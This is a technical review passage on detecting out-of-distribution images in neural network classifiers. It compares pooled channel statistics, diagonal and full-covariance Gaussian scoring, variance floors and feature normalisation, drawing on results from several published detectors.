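Resizing every image to one fixed size keeps n constant, but an image's original size and shape can still affect the statistics. Enlarging a small image makes it smoother, which weakens the response of filters for fine detail. Adding black bars to fit a wide image into a square also changes the statistics. For example, if the bars change a channel's map from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 1, 0), the mean falls from 1 to 0.75 and the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.43. The fitting images therefore need the same mix of original sizes and shapes as the images being scored.

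### Means against standard deviations

The closest precedent for this pooling step is a 2019 detector by Quintanilha and colleagues. According to Sastry and Oore, it feeds the means and standard deviations of channel activations to a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Its results were comparable to those of the Mahalanobis detector by Lee and colleagues, and it didn't need to slightly alter each input image as that detector does. However, the regression learns its weights from examples of anomalies, so its results don't show how well a Gaussian fitted only to normal data would do. Sastry and Oore also object that classifiers trained this way don't transfer between kinds of anomaly or between networks.

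Dong and colleagues tested means and standard deviations separately. Their Neural Mean Discrepancy is a vector whose entry for each channel is the image's spatial mean minus the channel's average over the training data. They trained a classifier on this vector, either a logistic regression or a three-layer network. Their "variance" discrepancy is the image's s minus the square root of the variance stored by batch normalisation, so it is actually a difference of standard deviations. The stored variance includes differences between images, which makes it too large for this purpose, but the error is constant for each channel and a trained classifier can correct for it. The five-step method avoids the error by fitting its own average to s.

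With a ResNet-34, and with CIFAR-10 as normal data and CIFAR-100 as near anomalies, the detector reached an AUROC of 95.4% using means, 95.3% using standard deviations and 95.6% using both. Either statistic alone therefore worked almost as well as the two together. The training data mattered more, since the AUROC on the same pair of datasets was 90.1% when Dong and colleagues trained the detector on block-shuffled images instead of real anomalies.

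### Maxima, minima and active fractions

Some detectors use the largest activation in each map instead of the mean. Sastry and Oore's results with higher-order Gram matrices indirectly support this choice. When they used one power at a time, higher powers, which emphasise the largest activations, improved detection in 24 of 28 tests. Higher powers did not improve detection for either network when CIFAR-100 images were the anomalies for a CIFAR-10 classifier, so the improvement may not extend to near anomalies.

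The maximum may not beat the mean and standard deviation together, even where it beats the mean alone. The maximum partly measures spread. It lies at most √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean, and reaches that limit when one activation is higher than the rest and the rest are equal, as in (0, 0, 0, 4). With 49 independent, normally distributed activations, it would lie about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean on average. A detector that has m and s can therefore estimate much of what the maximum would add. The maximum is also more sensitive to image size, since a larger map gives more chances for an extreme value.

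*DAVIS* compares these summaries directly. It uses only the penultimate layer, where it replaces each channel's mean m with either the channel's maximum or m + γs, where s is the standard deviation and γ is a fixed number. An existing detector then scores the new features. *DAVIS* chooses γ by treating normal images with added pixel noise as anomalies. This gave γ = 3 for all CIFAR networks, 0.5 for older ImageNet networks such as ResNet-50, and 2 for newer ones such as Swin-B, a transformer.

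The table shows average FPR95 in percent, and lower is better. Nearest-neighbour scoring measures the distance to the most similar normal images. SCALE rescales the classifier's features and DICE removes some of its weights, and both then compute scores from the classifier's outputs.

| Network and normal data | Scoring | Mean | m + γs | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, ImageNet-1k | nearest neighbour | 69.1 | 37.2 | 66.7 |
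| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-1k | nearest neighbour | 67.2 | 39.4 | 80.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet-1k | SCALE | 98.7 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| MobileNet-V2, ImageNet-1k | SCALE | 36.9 | 34.8 | 33.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | SCALE | 24.8 | 22.8 | 25.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | DICE | 30.9 | 13.5 | 10.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | DICE | 56.9 | 36.2 | 33.4 |

Adding the standard deviation helped in every row. The maximum was slightly better on the CIFAR networks and MobileNet-V2, but worse than the plain mean on ConvNeXt-B and ResNet-50. These results are averages over far anomalies, but the standard deviation can also help with near ones. On three harder ImageNet-1k test sets, m + γs with nearest-neighbour scoring lowered the average FPR95 from 83.4% to 59.0% on Swin-B and from 84.1% to 70.6% on ConvNeXt-B. Using the mean, standard deviation and maximum together gave a negligible further gain, and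 summarising with the median or the entropy worked badly.

It isn't clear why the maximum fails on the newer networks. *DAVIS* attributes existing detectors' poor performance on these networks to layer normalisation, which rescales each input separately, and to activation functions smoother than the ReLU. Its own experiments make the second explanation less likely for the maximum. In ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with two smoother functions, the maximum gave an FPR95 of 10.6% and 10.7%, almost the same as with the ReLU.

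Unlike *DAVIS*, the five-step method keeps m and s as separate features, so it needs no γ, and a rise in the mean can't cancel a fall in the standard deviation. But it can't pass these features to the classifier's output layer, which expects one number per channel, so the results with SCALE and DICE are only indirect evidence for the method. The nearest-neighbour results are more relevant because that detector, like the five-step method, measures distance from normal features.

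For each channel of a convolutional layer, Yahiaoui and colleagues record the minimum and maximum activation before the ReLU and the fraction of positions where it is positive, instead of the mean and standard deviation. Their detector groups similar training images within each class, stores the range of every feature in each group, and counts how many of a new image's features fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting group. The results below are AUROC in percent for a ResNet-18. The first row uses the penultimate features, which in a ResNet are spatial means.

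| Summary | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate features | 92.5 | 90.0 | 83.5 | 79.6 |
| Minimum | 94.3 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 77.9 |
| Maximum | 93.3 | 89.7 | 87.5 | 75.8 |
| Active fraction | 95.8 | 90.2 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
| All of them | 94.5 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 77.5 |

All the convolutional summaries beat the penultimate features on far anomalies but did worse on near anomalies for CIFAR-100. The comparison changes the layer as well as the summary, so it can't show that minima or active fractions are better than means at the same hook point. Yahiaoui and colleagues recommend the combination as the most robust choice, although it was best in only two of the four columns.

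If each map's activations followed a bell curve, m and s would determine the active fraction, making it largely redundant. For example, 84% of positions would be positive if m equaled s. Unlike m and s, the active fraction stays the same when a whole map is multiplied by a positive constant, so it is unaffected by a change that only makes a channel respond more strongly.

### Why the gain from the standard deviation varies so much

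Adding the standard deviation improved the result of Dong and colleagues by 0.2 percentage points and the Swin-B result in *DAVIS* by 32 points. Part of the difference arises because the first figure is AUROC and the second is FPR95, which can change a lot when many anomalies score close to the threshold. Measured by AUROC, the Swin-B result rose 4.6 points, from 87.0% to 91.6%, and the ResNet-50 result rose from 94.7% to 95.0%.

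Much of the remaining difference comes from how good the detector was before the change. The detector of Dong and colleagues already had an AUROC of 95.4% with means alone, and ResNet-50 with SCALE was at a similar level. The largest improvement was on EfficientNet-B0, where SCALE had missed 98.7% of anomalies. *DAVIS* also reports the best-performing pairing of its features with an existing detector for each network, which favours large gains.

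The number of layers a detector uses probably matters too, because the spread at one layer affects the mean at the next. For example, the maps (−1, 1) and (−3, 3) have the same mean but different standard deviations. A ReLU turns them into (0, 1) and (0, 3), which have means of 0.5 and 1.5. The next convolution's spatial means depend on these values, so a detector that uses the means from every convolution gets some information about spread indirectly. Dong and colleagues use all the convolutional layers, whereas *DAVIS* uses only the last feature maps, so no later layer can supply information about their spread. No experiment has isolated this effect, but it would explain why means and standard deviations performed so similarly in the multi-layer detector.

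Training on anomalies also reduces the need for a second statistic. A trained classifier can give a large weight to the few channels whose means separate normal from anomalous inputs. The five-step method weights every z-score equally, so it benefits less from useful features and is hurt more by useless ones.

Including the spatial standard deviations makes an anomaly harder to detect if it changes only the channel means. Suppose that a layer has 512 channels and that the z-scores of normal images are independent and Gaussian. The sum of the squared z-scores of the means then has a standard deviation of 32 across normal images. Including the spatial standard deviations doubles the number of terms and raises this to 45. If an anomaly adds 64 to the sum through its means alone, it lies 2 standard deviations above the average for normal images in the first case and 1.4 in the second. To bring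 it back to 2, its spatial standard deviations would have to add at least another 27, or about 40% of what the means contribute. Real channels are correlated, so the actual figures will differ.

The results from *DAVIS* suggest that the standard deviations are usually worth including in a detector that reads only one or two late layers, but the case for them is weaker in a detector that reads every layer. Because the layer score is a sum, the operator can store the contributions from the means and the standard deviations separately with negligible overhead, then check which one rose when the first real anomalies occur.

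## Scoring with a diagonal Gaussian model

The diagonal Gaussian turns an image's pooled statistics into one score. Fitting it takes little computation, because one pass over the normal images gives all its means and standard deviations.

### From likelihood to squared z-scores

Suppose a pooled statistic v has mean μ and standard deviation σ over normal images. Its Gaussian density is

p(v) = 1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(v − μ)²/(2σ²))

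which is highest at μ and falls away on both sides. The model ignores correlations, so the density of a list of D statistics is the product of D such terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign makes unusual images score high. The result is the negative log-likelihood:

L = ½(z₁² + … + z_D²) + (log σ₁ + … + log σ_D) + (D/2) log 2π

where each z is the z-score of one statistic.

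Only the first term depends on the image; the other two depend on the fit and are the same for every image. L therefore ranks images exactly as the sum of squared z-scores does, and both scores give the same AUROC and FPR95. For example, with two statistics whose standard deviations are 0.5 and 4, an image with z-scores of 1 and 2 has a sum of squares of 5 and an L of 5.03. An image with z-scores of 3 and 0 has a higher sum, 9, and a higher L, 7.03. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes the same equivalence for a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, which also includes the covariance of each pair of features.

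### Variances that differ between classes

A detector can also fit a Gaussian to each class and score an image by the Gaussian that fits it best. If each class has its own variances, the log σ terms differ between classes, and dropping them can change which Gaussian fits best.

Suppose a statistic has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in class A, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 4 in class B. A new value of 1.5 fits A better, even though its squared z-score is 2.25 under A and only 0.39 under B, because B's wide curve is low everywhere. Adding log σ to half the squared z-score accounts for this, giving 1.13 for A and 1.58 for B, where a lower score means a better fit.

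The log terms have a large effect when there are many statistics. Suppose classes A and B have the same means for 512 statistics, but B's standard deviations are twice A's. A typical image from class A has a sum of squares of about 512 under A but only 128 under B. The log terms add 710 more to B's total than to A's, so the image is correctly matched to A. Without them, the detector matches most anomalies to the most variable class and gives them low scores.

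*Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses the full log-likelihood whenever classes have separate covariances. With a single alarm threshold, however, nearly all the false alarms in the example would come from B, because typical normal images from B score about 1,222 and those from A about 512. A detector can avoid this by using the likelihood to choose the class and then scoring the image with that class's sum of squares alone. It can also share one set of variances among all classes, which makes the log terms equal again.

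### One global fit or one mean per class

The simplest version of the five-step method fits one Gaussian to all normal images and needs no class labels. Its disadvantage is that differences between classes widen the bell curves. Suppose half of the normal images come from a class with a mean of −3 and half from a class with a mean of 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The global fit has a mean of 0 and a variance of 10, of which 9 comes from the distance between the classes. An anomaly with a value of 0 gets a z-score of 0, the most normal score possible, although it lies three standard deviations from both class means. If the model instead uses a separate mean for each class and a shared variance, the anomaly's squared z-score is 9.

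A class-conditional diagonal model needs few parameters. With ten classes and 1,920 pooled statistics, it has 19,200 means and 1,920 shared variances. The true class is unknown at test time, so the detector computes the score for each class and keeps the lowest.

Separate class means are less useful if the classes overlap. Hong and colleagues describe a comparison in which a Mahalanobis detector did much worse on chest X-rays than on natural images, reportedly because the X-ray classes were less clearly separated. A global fit can still work well on such data. In *FRODO*, Çallı, Murphy and colleagues (2019) fitted one distribution to the intermediate activations of a ResNet-50 that detects emphysema in frontal chest X-rays. Mahalanobis distance at the best layer gave an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.80 for softmax confidence. Most of the anomalies were easy, such as X-rays of heads or arms,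 and they came from a different source than the normal images, which may have helped the detector. *FRODO* doesn't specify whether its covariance matrix was full or diagonal, so the result supports the global fit but not the diagonal model in particular.

### Nearly constant channels

A channel that never varies over the fitting images has a standard deviation of zero. If a new image gives a different value for that channel, the z-score is infinite. If it gives the same value, the z-score is 0/0, which a computer stores as "not a number" (NaN). The whole sum then becomes NaN, and testing whether it exceeds the threshold returns false, so the system classifies the image as normal.

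Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020) encountered this problem with ResNets in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*. Their diagonal score often failed on features read after the ReLU, because some channels were zero for all the normal images.

A tiny standard deviation can dominate the score, and it is harder to notice than a zero. If σ is 0.001 and a new value is 0.5 above the mean, the z-score is 500 and its square is 250,000, while 512 ordinary statistics add only about 512 in total. In *IGEOOD*, Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022) measured how much variances differ within a layer of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. At three of the four hook points, the largest variance was between 14 and 1,000 times the smallest. At the last one, the ratio was 7.6 × 10²⁰ because most of the variances there were close to zero.

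The usual remedy is a variance floor. *Visual Anomaly Detection for Reliable Robotic Implantation of Flexible Microelectrode Array* (2025) adds a small constant to every variance on the diagonal of its covariance matrix. One constant rarely suits every layer, because activations differ in scale. For example, 0.0001 is negligible for a channel with a variance of 1 but is 100 times the variance of a channel at 0.000001.

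A floor can instead follow the scale of the layer. Rippel and colleagues use shrinkage, which mixes the estimated covariance matrix with a simpler one. Applied to the variances alone, it replaces each σ² with

(1 − ρ)σ² + ρ · (average variance in the layer)

where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.01 and the average variance is 1, a constant channel gets a standard deviation of 0.1, while a channel with a standard deviation of 1 keeps it. The deviation of 0.5 then has a z-score of 5 and adds 25 to the sum, enough to register without drowning out the rest.

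### Skewed and heavy-tailed statistics

Pooled statistics often have a long upper tail, especially after a ReLU. Suppose a channel's mean follows an exponential distribution, which starts at zero and has equal mean and standard deviation. About 0.7% of normal images then have a channel mean more than four standard deviations above its average, compared with 0.003% for a Gaussian. With 512 independent statistics of this kind, the sum of squared z-scores has a standard deviation of 64 instead of 32, so real anomalies are harder to distinguish.

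The lowest possible value, zero, is only one standard deviation below the mean, so a channel whose activations are all zero adds just 1 to the score, the same as its average contribution for a normal image. This is a problem because anomalies mostly lower the channel statistics, according to *DAVIS*.

Whether real features follow a Gaussian seems to depend on the layer. Gomes and colleagues applied the Shapiro–Wilk test, which measures how closely a sample follows a Gaussian, to each spatial mean within each class. The averaged results were close to a perfect fit at the early and middle hook points of a DenseNet, but worse at the penultimate layer. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2020) argues instead that Gaussians suit the penultimate layer and may fit inner layers badly. Its evidence is indirect.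 With CIFAR-10 as normal data and SVHN as anomalies, replacing a linear reduction of the features with a nonlinear one raised AUROC from 94.5% to 98.9% at the innermost layer used, but lowered it slightly at the outermost.

The two findings are compatible because each feature can follow a bell curve on its own even when pairs of features have curved relationships. The diagonal model only requires each feature to follow a bell curve, so the direct test is more relevant to it. But that test was run on one class at a time, and a global fit over ten classes may still have to cover several peaks.

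A detector can also limit how much any one feature contributes. Gomes and colleagues use class means and shared diagonal variances, but measure distance with the Fisher–Rao distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They treat the new image as the centre of a Gaussian with the same standard deviations as the normal data. For one feature, their formula then simplifies to

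2√2 · arsinh(|z| / (2√2))

where arsinh, the inverse hyperbolic sine, is nearly linear for small values and logarithmic for large ones. A z-score of 2 becomes 1.86, but 10 becomes 5.6 and 100 becomes 12. The detector squares these distances and adds them up, so the last feature contributes 145 instead of 10,000. Simply capping each z-score at some maximum has a similar effect, and taking the logarithm of s before fitting can reduce its skew.

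### Why the stored batch-normalisation variance is too large

Batch normalisation's stored mean can replace the fitted mean of a channel's spatial mean m, but its stored variance can't replace the fitted variance. To see how large the error is, choose a random normal image and a random position in its feature map. The activation's deviation from the channel's overall mean μ splits into two parts:

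a − μ = (a − m) + (m − μ)

The first part is variation within the image and the second is variation between images. After squaring and averaging, the cross term vanishes, because a − m averages to zero in every map. This leaves the law of total variance:

variance of a = average of s² + variance of m

If a channel's maps for two images are (0, 0, 0, 4) and (2, 2, 2, 6), their spatial means are 1 and 3, which have a variance of 1. The variance within each map, s², is 3. The eight activations together have a variance of 3 + 1 = 4. Batch normalisation would store the 4, which gives a standard deviation of 2, while the spatial means have a standard deviation of 1. Using the stored value halves every z-score of the spatial mean and divides its square by four.

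The error grows with the size of the map. If all activations were independent, the standard deviation of m would be 1/7 of the stored value for a 7 × 7 map and 1/56 for a 56 × 56 map. The early layers' squared z-scores would then be about 3,000 times too small, and those layers would barely affect the total. Real activations depend on their neighbours and on the image, so the actual error is smaller, but it still differs between channels and changes their relative weights.

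Begon and Geurts accept this error in *Sample-free white-box out-of-distribution detection for deep learning* because they want a detector that works without data. They subtract the stored mean from each spatial mean, divide by the stored standard deviation, and average the squares over all batch-normalisation layers. This is the diagonal score for spatial means, but with the wrong variances. On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the score's AUROC was 100% for Gaussian noise and 80.3% for SVHN, but only 34.2% for Tiny ImageNet and 22.7% for LSUN, a collection of scene photographs.

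Tiny ImageNet and LSUN images therefore usually scored lower than normal ones, and the wrong weights may be partly responsible. A global mean could produce the same result even with correct variances, because images that activate no class's features strongly can lie closer to the centre than images from any known class. Refitting the variances on normal images would correct the weights but not the problem with the global mean.

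### What the diagonal model loses by ignoring correlation

Suppose two statistics have a correlation of 0.9 over normal images, so they nearly always rise and fall together. One new image has z-scores of (2, 2) and another has (2, −2). The diagonal model gives both a score of 8. A full Gaussian uses the squared Mahalanobis distance, which for two z-scores a and b with correlation r is

(a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

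The first image scores (8 − 7.2)/0.19, or about 4.2, and the second scores (8 + 7.2)/0.19, or 80. The second scores much higher because its combination of values almost never occurs in normal images, while the first image's combination is ordinary.

Ignoring correlation also makes normal scores more variable. If every pair of 512 Gaussian features has a correlation r, the sum of squares still has a mean of 512, but its variance becomes

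2(512 + 512 · 511 · r²)

For r = 0.3, the standard deviation is about 219, compared with 32 for independent features. An anomaly that adds 64 to the score then lies 0.3 standard deviations above the normal average instead of 2. Almost all of the extra spread comes from one direction, in which all the features rise or fall together. If image contrast drives that shared movement, normal images with high contrast will score far above average in every channel, and many real anomalies will not stand out from them.

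A channel's mean m and standard deviation s can also be correlated. Doubling every activation in a map doubles both, so if a channel responds more strongly to some images than to others, its m and s will often rise and fall together. A detector can model this by fitting one covariance between m and s for each channel, while still ignoring correlations between channels. For 512 channels, this requires only 512 extra numbers.

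Features in a trained network can be highly redundant. In the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Ndiour and colleagues found that the 512 features varied in only 85 independent directions, and 29 of these contained 99.5% of the variance. The next layer they examined was much less redundant, since its 256 features needed 239 directions to cover the same share. The diagonal model therefore counts the same deviation many times in the penultimate layer, and probably fewer times in the 256-feature layer.

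### What a full covariance matrix costs to estimate

For 1,024 features, a diagonal model needs 1,024 variances, while a full covariance matrix has 524,800 distinct entries. The detector also has to invert the full matrix, which magnifies errors in the directions where normal data varies least. If there are fewer images than features, some directions have no variation and the matrix has no inverse.

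Even several images per feature may be too few to estimate a full covariance matrix accurately. If the D features are Gaussian and the covariance is estimated from n images, the average squared distance of new normal images is about n/(n − D) times the correct value. With 2,000 features and 5,000 images, that is 1.67 times the correct value, while a diagonal model's error is below 0.1%.

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, simulated this case because it resembles fitting one CIFAR-10 class in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-101. With correct parameters, normal inputs would lie about 45 units from the mean. When the parameters were estimated from 5,000 training inputs, anomalies were distinguishable only beyond a distance of about 62. With 20,000 inputs, this limit fell to about 50. Estimation error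 most affects the detection of near anomalies because it hides their small difference from normal inputs.

The simulated features were independent, so a full covariance matrix offered no advantage. When Maciejewski and colleagues gave 1,000 of the 2,000 features a correlation of 0.5 in the normal data and left the anomalies uncorrelated, a t-statistic for the gap between the two groups rose from 95 to 1,278. Estimating correlations can therefore be worthwhile if anomalies do not share them.

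### Full and diagonal models on real images

The closest comparison to the five-step method comes from Rippel and colleagues. They took an EfficientNet-B4 trained on ImageNet, averaged each feature map over its spatial positions, and fitted one Gaussian per layer to the means from normal photographs of each product or material in MVTec AD, an industrial inspection dataset whose anomalies are often subtle defects. Unlike the five-step method, their detector leaves out spatial standard deviations and uses a network that was not trained on the normal data. The table shows average AUROC in percent. Euclidean distance treats every feature as having the same variance.

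| Layer | Euclidean | Diagonal | Full covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (shallowest) | 44.5 | 51.6 | 60.3 |
| Level 4 | 59.7 | 61.5 | 75.6 |
| Level 7 | 82.9 | 85.1 | 96.7 |
| Level 9 (deepest) | 83.3 | 87.8 | 93.1 |
| Sum of all levels | 75.3 | 79.5 | 94.8 |

The full covariance matrix did better at every level, by 11.6 points at level 7, but it needed shrinkage to be usable. Rippel and colleagues found that the directions with the least normal variation were the most useful for finding defects. The (2, −2) example shows why, since the difference between the two statistics hardly varies in normal images and a small change in it is therefore significant. Reducing features to their main directions of variation may thus discard the signal.

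As a compromise, Lee and colleagues used a separate mean for each class but one full covariance matrix for all classes. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN images as the anomalies, the resulting score had an AUROC of 93.9% when computed from the final features alone, compared with 89.9% for softmax confidence. It also beat Euclidean distance to the class means when the anomalies came from Tiny ImageNet.

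Their justification is that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance matrix lead to a softmax classifier. The term that is quadratic in the features is the same in every class's Gaussian log-density, so it cancels when the densities are converted to class probabilities. This leaves a linear function of the features for each class, as in a softmax layer. But a softmax classifier need not have Gaussian features. Ahuja and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found that the two clusters in its output layer had clearly different shapes. They add that the argument concerns only the final layer.

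They then compared the shared matrix with two more flexible models, a full covariance matrix for each class and a mixture of several Gaussians for each class. To be able to estimate these models, they first pooled the features and kept only the directions that contained 99.5% of the variance. The flexible models generally helped more in layers further from the output. With handwritten digits as normal data and pictures of clothing as anomalies, AUROC at the output layer was 92.1% with the shared matrix, 91.8% with separate matrices and 92.9% with mixtures. One layer further in, the figures were 75.3%, 93.5% and 92.9%. The shared matrix was still best at both inner layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against LSUN. None of these models is diagonal, but the results suggest that sharing variances across classes can worsen detection in inner layers.

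The diagonal model does better in comparisons on classifiers' penultimate-layer features. Maciejewski and colleagues tested four distances on spatial means from that layer, using a ResNet-101 for CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 for CIFAR-100. The table shows AUROC in percent.

| Normal data and anomalies | Euclidean | Diagonal, per class | Full, shared | Full, per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise | 98.8 | 94.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
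| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 93.0 | 86.6 | 91.1 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 78.2 | 85.9 |
| CIFAR-100, noise | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 75.2 | 85.9 | 81.8 | 81.3 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 73.3 | 69.8 | 65.7 | 69.4 |

No choice was best in every case. The shared full matrix was the worst of the four on both pairs of near anomalies, the opposite of what the defect-detection results suggest. Several differences could explain this. The defect detector used shrinkage, while the formulas of Maciejewski and colleagues do not, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class for 1,664 features, too few for an invertible matrix per class. A scratch on a familiar product may also break correlations between features that a photograph of a new kind of object leaves intact. The per-class diagonal scores were also at a disadvantage because they omit the log-variance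 terms.

Gomes and colleagues compared their diagonal detector with Lee and colleagues' full-covariance detector on six combinations of network and normal data. Both detectors combined their layer scores using weights learned from adversarial images, which are normal images with small changes meant to mislead the network. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the diagonal detector detected 79.5% of anomalies on average and the full-covariance detector 77.0%, but each did better in three of the six cases. The diagonal detector also had the advantage of an extra score from the network's outputs, so the result is best read as a tie.

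Gomes and colleagues justify the diagonal model partly by reporting that, in most rows of the covariance matrix, the variance is at least as large as all the other entries combined, which would make most correlations weak. But they also found that the full matrix at the first hook point was tens of millions of times more sensitive to estimation errors than its diagonal, so some combinations of channels there must be almost perfectly dependent, even if most pairs are only weakly correlated.

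*Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation* (Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues, 2020) reports the best results for modelling channels separately. Its detector fits a one-dimensional distribution to each channel's spatial mean, without class labels. It uses kernel density estimation instead of a Gaussian. This method places a small bump at each of 5,000 training values and averages the bumps, so it can fit distributions that are skewed or have several peaks. The paper also tests Gaussians, and models of whole layers instead of single channels. The table shows FPR95 in percent (lower is better) for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. The layer-wise Gaussian is the detector by Lee and colleagues, and iSUN is another collection of scenes.

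| Anomalies | Layer, Gaussian | Layer, kernel | Channel, Gaussian | Channel, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 15.5 | 24.1 | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 24.3 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 7.6 |
| LSUN | 28.7 | 28.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| iSUN | 29.5 | 33.5 | 7.5 | 6.1 |

Switching from layers to channels helped more than changing the shape of the density, and Gaussians even outperformed kernel estimates on SVHN. A Gaussian therefore seems adequate for most spatial means. But the channel-wise detector differs from a plain diagonal Gaussian in two ways. It adds densities rather than their logarithms, so no single channel can dominate the total, and it weights each channel with a logistic regression trained on normal and adversarial images. Erdil and colleagues point out that this regression takes dependencies between channels into account. The five-step method has no such weights, and some of the channel-wise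 detector's advantage may come from them.

Because the detector needs no class labels, Erdil and colleagues could also apply it to networks that outline structures in brain scans. With kernel estimates, its AUROC was between 89.3% and 96.8% for scans from other sites or of another type. This further supports using a global fit when a network has no classes to condition on.

Shrinkage can reduce the estimated correlations without removing them. If the features are first rescaled to have variance 1, the formula multiplies every correlation by 1 − ρ, so a ρ of 0 gives the full model and a ρ of 1 gives the diagonal one. In the earlier example, a ρ of 0.5 reduces the correlation from 0.9 to 0.45, and the images at (2, 2) and (2, −2) score about 5.5 and 14.5. Rippel and colleagues set ρ with a formula by Ledoit and Wolf that minimises the expected squared error of the estimated covariance matrix,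 so choosing ρ requires only normal data.

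## Standardising features and layer scores

A detector can standardise each channel, each image or the layer scores. Standardising each channel changes nothing if the detector then fits a diagonal Gaussian. Standardising each image removes information about how strongly the network responded, which has improved detection on most networks and worsened it on a few. Standardising the layer scores determines how much each layer counts towards the total.

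### Z-scoring each channel

Suppose a pooled statistic v has mean μ and standard deviation σ over the fitting images. Rescale it to w = (v − a)/b, where a and b are any constants and b isn't zero. The new statistic has mean (μ − a)/b and standard deviation σ/|b|, so its z-score is

(w − (μ − a)/b) / (σ/|b|) = ± (v − μ)/σ

and the square is the same as before. Z-scoring is the case where a = μ and b = σ. It gives every statistic a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the Gaussian that follows subtracts 0 and divides by 1. Every image keeps its layer score, and AUROC and FPR95 don't change. The same holds for a full covariance matrix, whose entries change by exactly the factors needed to cancel the rescaling.

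A variance floor breaks this equivalence. Suppose a nearly constant channel has a standard deviation of 0.001, and a new value lies 0.5 above its mean. Adding 0.01 to the raw variance gives a standard deviation of about 0.1 and a squared z-score of 25. If the detector z-scores the channel first, the deviation becomes 500 and the variance becomes 1. Adding 0.01 to that variance still gives a squared z-score of about 247,500. Shrinkage towards the average variance also fails after z-scoring, because all the variances are already equal. The floor therefore has to be added to the raw variances.

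Z-scoring matters for methods that don't already divide by the variances. Suppose channel A has a standard deviation of 10 and channel B has one of 0.1. An ordinary image lies 10 above the mean in A, which is one standard deviation, and an anomaly lies 1 above the mean in B, which is ten. Their Euclidean distances from the mean are 10 and 1, so the ordinary image gets the higher anomaly score. After z-scoring, the distances are 1 and 10. Nearest-neighbour scoring has the same problem when it uses Euclidean distance. Principal component analysis is also affected, because it finds the directions in which data vary most. Channel A accounts for 99.99% of the variance in this example, so a detector that keeps only enough directions to cover 99.5% would discard B.

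Squared Euclidean distance on z-scored features is the diagonal Gaussian score. Rippel and colleagues compared this score with Euclidean distance without z-scoring, and found that z-scoring raised AUROC on industrial defects by 1.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the layer. But when Maciejewski and colleagues divided by each class's own variances, AUROC fell in four of six comparisons. Dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies everything in the channel, including noise.

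### Scaling each image's features to unit length

The length of a feature vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing every entry by this length gives a vector of length 1 that points in the same direction. For example, (3, 4) has a length of 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). All the channels share this divisor, but it changes from image to image, so refitting the Gaussian can't cancel it. Z-scoring instead uses a different divisor for each channel and keeps those divisors the same for every image.

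The vector (6, 8) also becomes (0.6, 0.8), so the detector can't distinguish a strong response from a weak one with the same proportions. If a fogged lens halved every pooled statistic in a layer, the layer score wouldn't change. *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection* (2026) similarly warns that instance normalisation, which removes each input's own mean and scale, may hide anomalies that consist of unusual magnitudes.

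*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) nevertheless reports that scaling feature vectors to unit length usually improves detection. Its detector computes Mahalanobis distance on penultimate features, using a mean for each class and one full covariance matrix. Like the five-step method, it fits Gaussians to normal features, but it uses a single layer, models correlations and does not use spatial standard deviations.

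They wanted to explain why the detector works much better on some networks than on others. SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, missed 58.2% of the near anomalies in NINCO at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. A ViT trained with augreg, which combines image augmentation with regularisation, had a lower accuracy of 84.5% but missed only 31.3%.

The two models differed in how much the lengths of their feature vectors varied. If the feature vectors of a class followed a Gaussian, their lengths would be nearly constant, because random variation averages out over many features. With 1,024 independent Gaussian features of mean 0 and variance 1, the length is about 32, with a standard deviation of 0.7. When Müller and Hein drew artificial feature vectors from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B, the lengths varied little. The real lengths varied far more, both between classes and within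 them. On the augreg ViT, the real lengths were roughly as stable as they would be under a Gaussian.

On SwinV2-B, images with longer feature vectors received higher anomaly scores, whether or not they were anomalies. Many anomalies had short vectors and were mistaken for normal images. Lengthening the anomalies' vectors improved detection, and shortening them made it worse.

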